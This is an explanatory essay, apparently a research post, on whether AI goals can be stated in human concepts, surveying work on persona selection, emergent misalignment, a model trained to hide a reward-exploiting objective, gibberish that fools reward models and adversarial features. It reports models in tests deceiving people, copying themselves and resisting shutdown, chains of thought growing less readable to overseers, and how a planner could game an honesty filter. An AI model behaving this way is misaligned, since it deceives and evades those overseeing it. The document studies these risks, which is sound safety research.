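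The calculation favors the stronger feature, whether or not it is the one the developers intended. It also assumes that an existing feature can fit the rewards. If none can, the remaining errors keep changing the network, and long training might build a new feature.

A feature can also influence behavior without defining a goal. It might trigger an apology whenever a user sounds upset, even though the system isn't planning to bring anything about. A feature defines a goal only if the system chooses actions for their expected effect on what the feature represents.

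### Alignment by default and the natural proxy

Wentworth described a hopeful version of this process in *Alignment By Default* (2020). A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would contain their values, but nobody could easily pick them out and make them a machine's goal. Trained networks may make this easier, since some have a single neuron or direction that responds to trees. The 70% figure for the things people care about comes from this essay, where it was Wentworth's estimate of the chance that networks trained for prediction would represent human values in a similarly simple way.

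Developers cannot reward human values directly. They have to collect data about what people want, and every collection method has biases. Training can therefore attach the goal to human values or to the data-collection process, which for human ratings is roughly "what raters approve of". The process fits the data better because it produced the data. Wentworth hopes the data will be too noisy for training to separate the two. The network would then use the model of human values it already has to predict the ratings.

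For example, suppose that human values predict 90% of the raters' choices, and a detailed model of the raters, including their weakness for long answers, predicts 92%. In 100 comparisons, the detailed model gets about two more right, which could easily be chance. In 100,000 comparisons, it gets about 2,000 more right, and training is likely to favor it. So the hope that training will tie the AI's goal to human values grows weaker as developers collect more data and train harder.

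Wentworth accepted that perhaps no amount of noise would work, since the data must also be good enough to point to human values at all. Assuming the network represents those values in a simple way, he gave a 10–20% chance that training would use them. He put the chance of the whole path working at about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long run. The main failure he expected was a system that learns to appear to do what people want.

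A goal of this kind would be wrong, but people could describe it briefly and accurately as "trying to get high ratings." To predict what the system would do, they would also need to know the raters' quirks, but they designed the rating process and can study it.

Ben Pace, a commenter on the essay, was more worried about networks that develop their own goals during training and hide them until they are powerful enough to act. The natural abstraction hypothesis only partly addresses this worry. If a concept is natural, the network will probably learn it correctly, so we have less reason to expect a goal based on a distorted copy. But the network could learn the concept perfectly and use it only to appear well behaved.

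Wentworth later agreed with Yudkowsky, under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, that ordinary training will not robustly aim an AI, which fits his low odds. Yudkowsky doubts that it would even if the intended concept has a fairly short translation into the AI's ontology. Wentworth has more hope for methods such as "retargeting the search", in which researchers would find the part of a network that searches for ways to reach a goal, then connect it to a concept of their choice. This requires a network that has such a part.

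If both are right, training that misses the intended concept may still attach the goal to another human concept, such as approval.

### Concepts that come early

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, written in 2025 shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic, Joe Carlsmith says that current models must learn very early what people mean by "helpfulness", "harmlessness" and "honesty". A system can understand these concepts without caring about them, but he thinks learning them so early makes them more likely to structure what it does care about.

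He contrasts this with evolution. Natural selection favored people whose genes spread, but it could not have given them the goal of spreading their genes, because until recently nobody had the concept. It could only give them drives, such as hunger and lust, that usually led to their genes spreading. In a language model, the relevant concepts are available before post-training begins.

Carlsmith notes that models in tests have deceived people, tried to copy themselves elsewhere and resisted being shut down. They mostly did so for reasons people can recognize, such as being helpful, avoiding harm or finishing the task, or perhaps a drive for power or survival. He had not yet seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue to pursue a strange goal. This is some evidence for expressible goals, but people are also more likely to notice a goal they recognize, and behavior that served an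 alien goal might look like a random error.

He concedes a good deal to the other side. If people really understood how current AIs make decisions, he thinks it quite plausible that the motives would turn out to be very strange, and that this would persist or increase in more powerful systems. Some published chains of thought, the text that a model writes while working through a problem, give him a creepy impression of an alien mind. (A model could also use strange language to reason about an ordinary goal, such as passing a test.)

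Carlsmith adds that a tangle of heuristics isn't necessarily alien, since human behavior comes from one too. He would judge an AI by its overall pattern of behavior, which is reasonable for deciding whether a system is safe to use. But expressibility is a stricter standard, because a tangle could behave in familiar ways in every situation people have seen and still do things elsewhere that no short description covers.

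### The persona selection model

To predict a story or a forum argument, a language model has to represent what each person in it believes and wants. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three researchers at Anthropic, argue that pretraining therefore teaches the network to simulate many characters, or personas, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On their account, the Assistant's traits then largely determine how the product behaves.

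In its strictest form, the idea is that each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. If a training example gives answer y to request x, the probability of each possible character h changes according to Bayes' rule:

P(h | x, y) ∝ P(h) × P(y | x, h).

Suppose the network initially gives a 99% chance that the Assistant is helpful and a 1% chance that it is malicious. When asked for ordinary code, a malicious Assistant would insert a security hole half the time, and a helpful one would do so once in 1,000 times. After one example of insecure code, the probability of malice rises from 1% to about 83%. But if the user had asked for insecure code, either Assistant would probably have written it, and the probability would have stayed near 1%. These numbers are invented, but experiments have found the same pattern. Training on insecure code can make a model malicious in general,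 and rewriting the requests to ask for insecure code largely prevents this.

Marks and colleagues consider it too strong to treat all post-training as an update of this kind, but they think the rough picture explains some odd results. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. In another experiment, researchers began a private thought for Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, about not revealing "my secret goal of", and let the model continue. The goal it supplied was making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded any such goal. They think the model more likely drew on stories about AI. (The researchers had already written that there was a secret goal, so this is not evidence that the model had one.)

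If this account is right, dangerous motives should look familiar. Marks and colleagues expect them to come from traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment. They also expect a deceptive Assistant to use much the same internal features that the network uses to represent deceptive people in its pretraining text. Researchers looking for those features would then have plenty of examples.

### Inside a misaligned model

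Researchers have tested this most closely in emergent misalignment, where training a model to misbehave in one narrow area makes it misbehave in many others. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by training GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found that training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance has the same effect. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ways to make money quickly.

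To see what had changed inside GPT-4o, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They ran the model on 44 questions before and after the harmful training and picked the 1,000 features whose average activity had risen most. They then "steered" with each feature by adding its direction to the network's activity while the model answered, and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers.

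They call the strongest feature the "toxic persona". In pretraining-style text, it is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed such answers. Its activity separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm or satire.

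The feature's activity was also an early sign of misalignment. It rose when only 5% of the training answers were bad, although none of the tested answers were misaligned at that level. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

Several findings suggest that general misalignment is easy to learn. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) argue it is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. This would make sense if "give harmful answers" uses an existing feature, while "give harmful answers about medicine and good ones about everything else" requires an extra condition. Wang and colleagues describe another experiment, in which Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with one of the simplest possible changes to a network. The change affected a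 single table of weights, and could only detect one pattern in the table's input and add one direction to its output.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and receives only a score for each, which conveys much less information than example answers. Yet when Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for incorrect answers, it also became broadly misaligned. They infer that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. In its chain of thought, the trained model sometimes mentioned taking on another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

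In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four openly available models. Harmful training made up to 35% of those models' answers misaligned. Steering an otherwise well-behaved model with a single feature, which responds to attempts to bring out an "evil" assistant, raised the rate to 62%. The researchers chose their candidate features partly by reading descriptions of them, which could have biased the search toward familiar ideas. But steering with features picked at random from those that had changed most almost never produced coherent misaligned answers.

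They then searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Training models on these documents did not reliably make them misaligned, but training them on questions and answers that another model had written from the same material did. A possible explanation, based on the persona selection model, is that a villainous answer to a user's question is much stronger evidence about the Assistant than a story about a villain. Vetter and colleagues conclude only that the form of the answers, or the phrasing that models use, matters as well as the content.

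### How general the change is

Li and colleagues dispute that emergent misalignment is a change of persona. They used the network's internal activity before the harmful training to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from the prompts used in that training. Closer prompts drew more harmful answers afterward. Over 12 combinations of model and training data, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before the harmful training. They averaged the harmfulness scores in groups of up to 20 prompts and used the best layer of each network, which strengthens the correlation, but the pattern held across many layers.

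Li and colleagues argue that distance should not matter much if the models had simply become evil characters. They compared the trained models with four they had only instructed to be evil, whose correlations averaged −0.08. Those correlations ranged from −0.66 to 0.69, so the average is less clear than it looks.

Their evidence against a single direction for misalignment is stronger. In one model, the directions they extracted after training on bad medical advice and on bad financial advice were very similar (cosine similarity 0.77), but the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code were nearly orthogonal (−0.04). Removing the medical direction from the model trained on bad medical advice reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised the rate to 15.3%.

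Wang and colleagues had also found that different training data activated different combinations of features, and that insecure code produced the most distinctive combination. The two studies are compatible with there being several familiar features, each of which matters in some cases. Someone who had found the "toxic persona" could recognize part of what had gone wrong, but could not fully describe what the model would do in every context. Li and colleagues tested only training on example answers, so their results may not apply to reinforcement learning.

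*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) raises doubts about how stable these changes are. Wang and colleagues had earlier almost eliminated misaligned answers with 120 examples of secure code. Recovery also seemed almost immediate at first in the *Mirage* experiments, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. After the researchers equalized the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. They found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment. A tendency that changes this easily may be too shallow to count as a goal.

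### A planted objective

Researchers can also plant a goal in a model, so that they know the right answer when they look for it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Sam Marks and others trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during post-training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated it. The model could reveal its objective when asked to write in a voice other than the Assistant's. With one method of this kind, 11.4% of the samples revealed information about the biases.

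Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. They first trained it on documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for film recommendations or for unnecessary decimal places. They then rewarded it for exploiting most of these biases, leaving out five. The model also learned to exploit those five more often. So besides teaching it particular habits, the rewards had strengthened something more general, roughly the concept "what reward models like".

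This goal resembles the natural proxy in Wentworth's essay. A film recommendation at the end of an explanation of photosynthesis looks bizarre only to someone who does not know the goal.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found a feature that was active when the model exploited many of the biases. It came from a sparse autoencoder trained on the original Llama, before anyone had planted the goal. In the original model, the feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects, and also to text about machine learning. An auditor who read only its old description might have concluded that the model cared about chemistry. Post-training can give a feature a different role, so knowing what it meant in pretraining may not be enough to state the goal. The researchers are unsure whether finding this feature would have helped an audit.

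The audit shows that an AI can acquire a general goal based on a concept that training documents supplied. It is weaker evidence about goals that arise by accident, because the researchers described this goal in English before the model learned it.

### Features that current tools can see

Marks and colleagues caution that their own evidence may be skewed, because features that post-training reuses may be easier to interpret than those it creates. Researchers would then mostly find reused features, even if new ones were common.

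The way researchers build their tools adds to this problem. Wang and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoder on pretraining data because they expected the important features to form in pretraining. Such a tool will tend to represent any later change in terms of features that already existed. The team chose the ten features for their effect on behavior, so the "toxic persona" clearly matters, but they could not have chosen a feature the tool lacked. They also note that they already knew which misbehavior to look for and that the harmful training was brief. Longer training might need tools that directly compare the network before and after.

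Marks and colleagues cite a study by Minder and colleagues in which fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. Such features often concern refusing requests, responding to false information or the model's own emotions. They are easy to describe, which suggests that post-training added little that was alien. But a goal may depend on only one feature, so the small percentage is limited reassurance.

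### Agency outside the persona

Even if researchers understood the Assistant completely, something else in the network might have goals. Marks and colleagues discuss a range of views. At one extreme, the network is a "shoggoth", a fictional tentacled monster, that plays the Assistant for its own inscrutable reasons. At the other, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals.

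A "router" is an intermediate possibility. If developers reward a model for keeping users engaged, the network might learn to try different personas until one holds a particular user's attention. The system as a whole would then behave as if it had the goal of engaging users, even if none of the personas had that goal. People could easily state this goal, but studying the personas would not reveal it. Marks and colleagues expect a router's goal to be predictable from the rewards, because the mechanism would be simple.

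Marks and colleagues observe that post-trained models given text outside a chat usually continue it, as a pretrained model would. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was given only a request for a poem about cats, it treated the request as a fragment of a data file and completed the file. They present this observation as evidence against the view that a shoggoth's goal might not be expressible at all.

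Sometimes the Assistant's preferences show up even when the model is writing as the user. In one experiment, text in a user's voice announced a coin flip that would give the AI a task it liked on heads and one it disliked on tails. Asked to continue the user's text, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the experiment, the pretrained network gave both outcomes about equal probability. Either the network itself has acquired preferences, or the Assistant's traits have carried over into other text. In both cases, the preferences were the Assistant's, and therefore familiar.

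Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behavior without any persona, as it did in AlphaZero. Marks and colleagues think language models mostly reuse personas because this is an easy way to do well in conversations. They expect models to rely on personas less if developers massively scale up post-training, and perhaps if they train AIs on very unfamiliar work, such as reading industrial sensors or genomes, or running hundreds of factories directly. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, but they had not noticed their account becoming less useful.

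### Training for very hard objectives

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is less confident that a good persona would survive. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he cites the persona selection model as an example of methods that try to focus a model on an "aligned" part of what it learned in pretraining. He thinks their weakness is that further optimization can undo them. If developers train a model with generally aligned thoughts for long enough to achieve very hard objectives, it can learn motivated reasoning, bending those thoughts to reach the goal. He believes recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model were probably an example.

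In terms of the toy calculation, the existing features no longer fit the rewards well enough, so training keeps changing how the network uses them. For example, a model that has a rule against causing harm might earn more reward by reasoning its way to the conclusion that a particular computer system is only a simulation. Its reasoning would still mention harm, but the concept would have less and less influence on what it did. Someone reading that reasoning would find only familiar concepts and could easily misjudge the goal.

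Pachocki does not report an experiment that isolates this effect. Motivated reasoning is a human fault, and the goal in his scenario, achieving the objective, is also expressible. The greater danger for expressibility is that people will lose evidence about what the goal is. OpenAI has relied mainly on reading models' chains of thought, and Pachocki reports that this is becoming less dependable because models now do more without writing out their reasoning and are getting better at manipulating the reasoning they do write.

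It is less clear whether long reinforcement learning also creates new concepts. *Select and Improve* (2026) studied this training in mathematics and found that it mostly refined patterns of reasoning from pretraining and produced no new ones. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, found more novelty. They trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to simplify logical circuits. Afterward, it could find valid short solutions within 16 attempts that the original model rarely found in 1,024. They conclude that pretraining provides weak ingredients and reinforcement learning can turn them into reliable strategies.

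Both studies are about strategies, and a system can use a new strategy to pursue an old goal. But Carlsmith mentions that an AI might come to value something for its own sake, such as power, that it first valued only as a means. The same could happen with a strategy built by reinforcement learning, if the strategy earned rewards consistently enough. The AI's goal would then rest on a concept that nobody had written about. To see whether such concepts are becoming harder to interpret, researchers could examine one model at many points during a long run of reinforcement learning, training new interpretability tools each time. They could then test how well people predict when the model's new features will be active.

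## Goals built on features with no human counterpart

A network that learns to predict will use any pattern in its data that helps, whether or not people can perceive it, so some of its features may have no human counterpart. A goal built on those features could be alien even if the network also had all our concepts. The clearest evidence that such features exist comes from image classifiers.

### Patterns that people cannot see

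An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it. An altered photograph of a dog might look unchanged to a person, while the network labels it a cat. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that these errors can arise because networks use patterns that people don't notice but that really do predict the label. Many researchers had previously regarded the errors as malfunctions.

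They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. Suppose there are two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label,

E[y × f(x)] > 0,

where E is the average over the data. It is robust if it stays useful even after an adversary has made the most damaging small change δ to each input:

E[min y × f(x + δ)] > 0, taking the minimum over the changes allowed.

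A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a network only for accuracy, so it doesn't favor robust features, such as a dog's ears, over other predictive patterns.

To show that non-robust features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each photograph in a collection so that a standard network assigned it to a different class, then relabeled it with that class. To a person, the results look like ordinary pictures with the wrong labels. The researchers trained new networks on these pictures and tested them on unaltered, correctly labeled photographs.

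In one version, they chose each new class at random, so the visible content of the pictures was almost unrelated to the labels. In another, they replaced each class with a fixed alternative, for example labeling all dogs as cats. A network that learned from the visible features in that version would call real dogs cats and do worse than random guessing. The table gives the accuracy on unaltered photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten classes, and from a reduced version of ImageNet.

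| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Gabriel Goh later found that a little of the accuracy with random labels could come from visible features that had leaked into the alterations. This leakage can't explain the result with fixed labels, because the visible features in that case pointed to the wrong answer.

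Different networks also seem to learn some of the same invisible features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the pictures with fixed new labels. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original network. In Wentworth's terms, this is convergence without human-compatibility, because the networks converge on summaries that people do not use.

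Wentworth expects convergence to require some pressure toward solutions that tolerate small changes, and ordinary training on images applies little of it. Adversarial training applies much more, because the network must classify each picture correctly even after the small alteration most likely to fool it. Ilyas and colleagues compare this to building a human assumption into the network, since people decided which changes shouldn't matter.

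### Shared features and accidents of one network

Later work divided adversarial examples by their cause. Ilyas and colleagues had acknowledged that Preetum Nakkiran could construct some that do not transfer between networks and are useless for training a new one. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular network's weights.

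Researchers also disagree about how foreign the useful non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but are linked to visible ones, which would make the features easier to interpret than they seem. Others respond to artifacts of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that these features are useful in general. It found that they help networks trained to assign labels but are of little use to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of an image. This suggests that they are shortcuts for one kind of task, and that a learner that had to handle many tasks would benefit less from relying on them.

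*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, asks whether people would use these features in their own categories if they could recognize them. They might use some. An invisible pattern that many networks find in the same data is a regularity that people could study, as they have studied radio waves. But if a goal depends on an accident of one network, people have nothing to study outside that network.

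Inputs called metamers provide evidence of such accidents. In color science, metamers are two mixtures of light that differ physically but look identical to people. Feather and colleagues (2023) created an equivalent for neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They recorded the activity that a natural image or sound produced at one stage of a network, then adjusted a noisy input until it produced almost the same activity. When they matched a late stage, people often could not recognize the result, although the network treated it like the original. Other networks often failed to recognize it too. Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognize, but not fully recognizable.

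Adversarial examples show that a network can respond to differences people ignore. Metamers are inputs that a network treats as the same even though they look obviously different to people. If a system's goal were to produce whatever its network encodes as a cat, a patch of static could satisfy that goal as well as a cat could, so "it wants cats" would be a badly incomplete description of the goal.

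### Ten thousand weak features

A goal could depend on features like these without anyone noticing in training. Suppose that a system scores outcomes by

score = h + 0.001 × (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₁₀,₀₀₀).

Here h is a feature that people recognize, such as whether the user got a correct answer. The w's are weak features with no human counterpart. Each feature is equally likely to be +1 or −1, independently of the others.

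On ordinary inputs the weak features mostly cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation of √10,000 = 100, so they typically shift the score by about 0.1, and the human feature accounts for 99% of the variation in the score. If one ordinary outcome has h = +1 and another has h = −1, only a 14-standard-deviation difference in the weak features' sum could reverse their order, which will never happen in practice. Anyone who studied this system's choices in training would conclude that its goal is h, and every test on ordinary inputs would support that conclusion.

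At the optimum, all the features are +1. The human feature then contributes 1 point, its maximum, and the weak features contribute 10, for a score of 11. In general, n weak features of weight w typically contribute about w√n and at most wn, so their contribution can grow by a factor of √n, which is 100 here.

The type of search matters more than the amount. If the system picked the best of a million ordinary inputs with h = +1, the weak features would add only about 0.5. But a system that could adjust features individually would start with about 5,000 weak features at the wrong value and gain 0.002 by correcting each one. After 500 corrections, the weak features would contribute as much as h. If keeping h at +1 forced more than 1,000 weak features to the wrong value, the system would score higher by setting h to −1, which loses only two points.

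Weights this small could easily arise by accident. Suppose developers fit the score to a million ratings with random errors of about one point. An irrelevant feature would then get a weight of around 1/√1,000,000 = 0.001, with a random sign. A second network trained on different ratings would get different signs and therefore have a different optimum.

The example assumes that the features vary independently, but real features rarely do. A camera pointed at a real scene cannot produce most combinations of pixel patterns, so a robot that had to arrange objects in a room would fall far short of 11 points. A system that could write the pixels directly would come much closer. Either system's goal can look human in training and turn out to be mostly non-human when the system pursues it hard enough. As with the last digit of the thermometer reading, knowing the shared concept gives no information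 about the rest of the goal.

### The answers that reward models rate highest

Reward models, which score answers during post-training, come close to a written-down goal. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) looked for the answers that ten of these models scored highest for the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They tested every token in each model's vocabulary, which contained about 128,000 or 256,000 words, word fragments, symbols and pieces of code, depending on the model.

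The highest-scoring words were mostly human ideals. One model ranked "love" and "felicity" first, and its top words also included "wonder", "hope" and "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realization that every passerby has a life as vivid as one's own. Another model ranked "freedom" first. The first model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violent crimes. The second gave them mostly to scraps of code, but "homosexuals" was also near the very bottom. That is an ugly flaw, but one that people can describe. Christian and colleagues suspect that it arises because words for minority groups appear mainly in the rejected answers of the training data.

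The models also differed from each other and from people. Christian and colleagues compared their rankings with an online poll in which more than 12,000 people ranked thousands of things, people and concepts. On a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, the models' agreement averaged 0.29 with people and 0.55 with each other. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and one ranked "Sports bra" first. Some of the differences come from pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama favored words about agency, and those built on Gemma favored words about communion with others. More training on human preferences weakened both tendencies.

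A search over single tokens cannot go far from ordinary language. When Christian and colleagues searched over short sequences, formatting affected the scores. The first model scored "LOVE" at 4.6, but at 9.0 with the asterisks that mark bold type on either side. For longer answers, the best string they found contained the phrase "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!", which has recognizable themes but is not something a person would write.

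Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, searching for meaningless text that would score highly with a reward model that ranked first on a leading benchmark. Answers by OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 17.5 points. Gibberish averaged 33.6 points with one version of their method and 43.8 with another, in which every piece of gibberish outscored the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt.

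This is the pattern in the example with 10,000 features. On ordinary answers, the score agreed with human judgment well enough to top a benchmark, but at the extremes it was high for something people would not recognize as an answer. We can't tell from this result whether the high scores came from thousands of weak features or from one serious flaw. This matters because people could describe a single flaw once they found it.

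When developers train a language model against a reward model, they usually penalize it for moving far from its original behavior, which helps keep gibberish out of its answers. This penalty is part of the training process, so a system that adopted the reward model's score as its own goal would not necessarily adopt the penalty too.

### Inputs that language models prefer

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), by Richard Ren and others, reports a similar search on the preferences that language models express. The researchers showed models pairs of conversations, formatted as if the model had taken part, and asked which one made it "more happy / less sad" (Williams 2026, *Do bots feel bad?*). From the answers they fitted a utility function, which gives each experience an average value and a spread. Larger models made more consistent choices.

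The researchers then optimized inputs to win such comparisons. The optimized text was readable. For one version of Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model, it was a list of comforts, including sunlight through leaves, the smell of fresh bread and a loved one's hand. In contrived comparisons, models preferred text like this to saving a human life.

With images, the search instead produced pictures that look like static to people. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a guide to the study, describes how the search started from uniform noise and adjusted the pixels over 500 steps. By about step 75, the image scored higher than the best natural picture. In a ranking with 644 descriptions of events, models placed the finished images above 97–100% of the descriptions, including "cancer is cured".

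Models also chose these images without being asked for an opinion. In one test, a model had four options that looked alike and learned from experience which kind of image each led to. Over 100 rounds, three models picked the optimized images 61%, 78% and 82% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. An image optimized for one model had little or no effect on another, which suggests that the effect depends on accidental features of the first model's weights.

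The Center for AI Safety calls these preferences alien because a model can rank a cozy afternoon above a cure for cancer. That preference is bizarre, but it isn't alien by the definition used here, because one sentence can fully express it. A preference for the images, which look like static, is a better candidate. But when the researchers asked models what the images showed, the models described kittens, baby pandas, smiling faces and a Buddha in a garden.

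It is also unclear whose preferences these are. Gioino (2026), in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, quotes the philosopher Jeff Sebo as saying that the system may be playing a character and representing what a helpful assistant would feel. Williams argues that the methods do not adequately separate pleasure and displeasure from preferences, value judgments or role-play. Even if the methods measure only preferences, a preference between two inputs is not yet a goal that a system would plan to achieve.

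### Whether the system wants them

When a model picks static over every real photograph, it may simply be making a mistake. Marks and colleagues take this view of a related case, in which apparently nonsensical strings cause language models to comply with harmful requests. They think such a string exploits a bug in the network and spoils its portrayal of the Assistant, much as a novelist's characters might behave oddly if the novelist wrote while drunk. They doubt that the network represents the Assistant as a character who becomes more obliging after reading the string.

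The kittens fit this explanation. If the model mistakes the static for an extremely appealing picture of kittens, then it prefers kittens, which is a familiar goal. Its repeated choice of the static is consistent with this, because it would presumably have made the same mistake every time.

But a choice is a mistake only if it fails to meet some standard. A person who buys a forged painting has made a mistake because she wanted a genuine one and would return the forgery if she found out. Researchers could test a model in a similar way by letting it learn that an option leads to computer-generated static, perhaps from another system's description of each image, and seeing whether it switches to photographs of kittens. If it did, choosing the static was a mistake. If it had learned what the image was and kept choosing it, the preference would be for whatever the static sets off inside the network.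 Observing the model's choices would be better than asking it, since it could simply answer as a sensible assistant would.

A similar method could show which details drive a choice. In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep gives models controlled choice tasks, systematically alters the images, and infers the models' visual preferences from their choices. The aim is to understand agents that decide what to click, recommend or buy on the web.

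When a reward model gives gibberish a high score, developers can call it an error because it isn't what they wanted, but nothing else in the reward model conflicts with the score. The same would apply to a planning system that judged outcomes by one learned feature. Its planner would search for whatever activated the feature most, and would find cases where the feature was wrong. So the explanation that Marks and colleagues give works best for systems that have a rich character and check what they see against other knowledge, and it is less reassuring about systems that only optimize a score.

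We could always describe such a goal as "whatever most activates this feature in this network". That description is short and accurate, but people couldn't use it to say what the system would produce unless they could run the network. The description "easy for it to process", from the discussion of reflective concepts, has the same limitation.

### Classifying and maximizing

Carlsmith compares AI motives to image classifiers, which are useful despite adversarial examples. A classifier can be reliable on the pictures it is actually given, including many unlike those in its training data, without matching human judgment on every possible picture. Similarly, he argues, an AI with somewhat alien motives might still refuse every opportunity to seize power that it actually encounters.

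He distinguishes classifying cats from creating the most cat-like image possible. The second requires a much closer match to the human concept because it puts the concept itself under optimization pressure. He hopes that an AI's scruples will work like a classifier. An honest person rules out dishonest actions and then chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest action available.

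The 10,000-feature score supports his claim, as long as nothing optimizes against it. Suppose that h now represents whether an action is honest, and that the system uses the score only to reject actions that score below zero. This filter would pass a dishonest action only if the weak features added more than 1 to the score. On ordinary actions that is 10 standard deviations, so the filter is practically perfect even though 10,000 of its 10,001 features have no human counterpart.

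But the system may also have an ambitious goal and look for plans that will pass the filter. A dishonest plan would normally have about 5,000 weak features at −1, and changing just over 500 of them would get it accepted. Carlsmith notes that if an AI has a motive not to lie but could gain by deceiving people, its search for alternatives will put pressure on the exact boundary of its concept of lying. A filter must therefore closely match the human concept when another part of the system is optimizing against it, even if the system never tries to maximize the filter's score.

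Carlsmith also accepts that unfamiliar concepts make a system's behavior harder to predict, and that an AI that could destroy the world must meet a far higher standard than an image classifier. His analogy is a good reason not to equate alien motives with disaster. But it does not show that those motives can be expressed in human terms, and how far it supports safety depends on how hard the system searches.

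He is unsure how to find what is most cat-like to a network. Prompting an image generator for the most cat-like picture gives quite reasonable results, but he leans toward searching for the input the network rates highest, because people don't necessarily know what tastes best to them either. The experiments on preferred inputs suggest that the method matters a great deal, since one search produced readable comforts and another in the same research produced static.

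### Whether a network has one list of features

Calling a goal a sum of 10,001 features assumes there is a correct way to count them. Different runs of a sparse autoencoder produce partly different lists of features, and the list also changes with the number of features the autoencoder is allowed. Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared autoencoders of different sizes trained on the same network. Some features in the larger ones captured information the smaller ones had missed, while others were more specialized versions of features the smaller ones already had.

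Leask and colleagues also trained a second autoencoder on the features found by the first, to see whether those features had parts, and many did. For example, a feature for Einstein split into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. Making the dictionary larger therefore does not bring it steadily closer to a final set of basic units. They suggest choosing a size that suits the question.

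This freedom can make a goal easier to state. If a system's goal concerned Einstein, one dictionary would describe it with a single feature and another would need several, and people could simply use the shorter description. But a short list can also be deceptive. In the 10,000-feature example, one can define a new feature

v = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₁₀,₀₀₀) / 100.

On ordinary inputs v has a standard deviation of 1, and the whole score becomes h + 0.1 × v. The goal now has two features instead of 10,001, although the system is the same. People still could not say what v is without listing its parts. How expressible a goal is depends on how much explanation a person would need to understand each feature, so the number of features is a poor measure of it.

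Kumar and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic doubt in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They compared small networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images over many generations by picking the ones they liked. The others learned to draw the same pictures through gradient descent. The two kinds of network produced nearly identical pictures but had different internal structure. Changing a single weight in the bred skull network could open and close the mouth, while changing a weight in the trained one tended to distort the picture in ways that matched no meaningful part of it.

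They call the second condition a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as the symmetry of a face, in several disconnected pieces. It is entangled because a single piece also affects things that ought to be separate. They hypothesize that large networks trained in the usual way may have the same problem.

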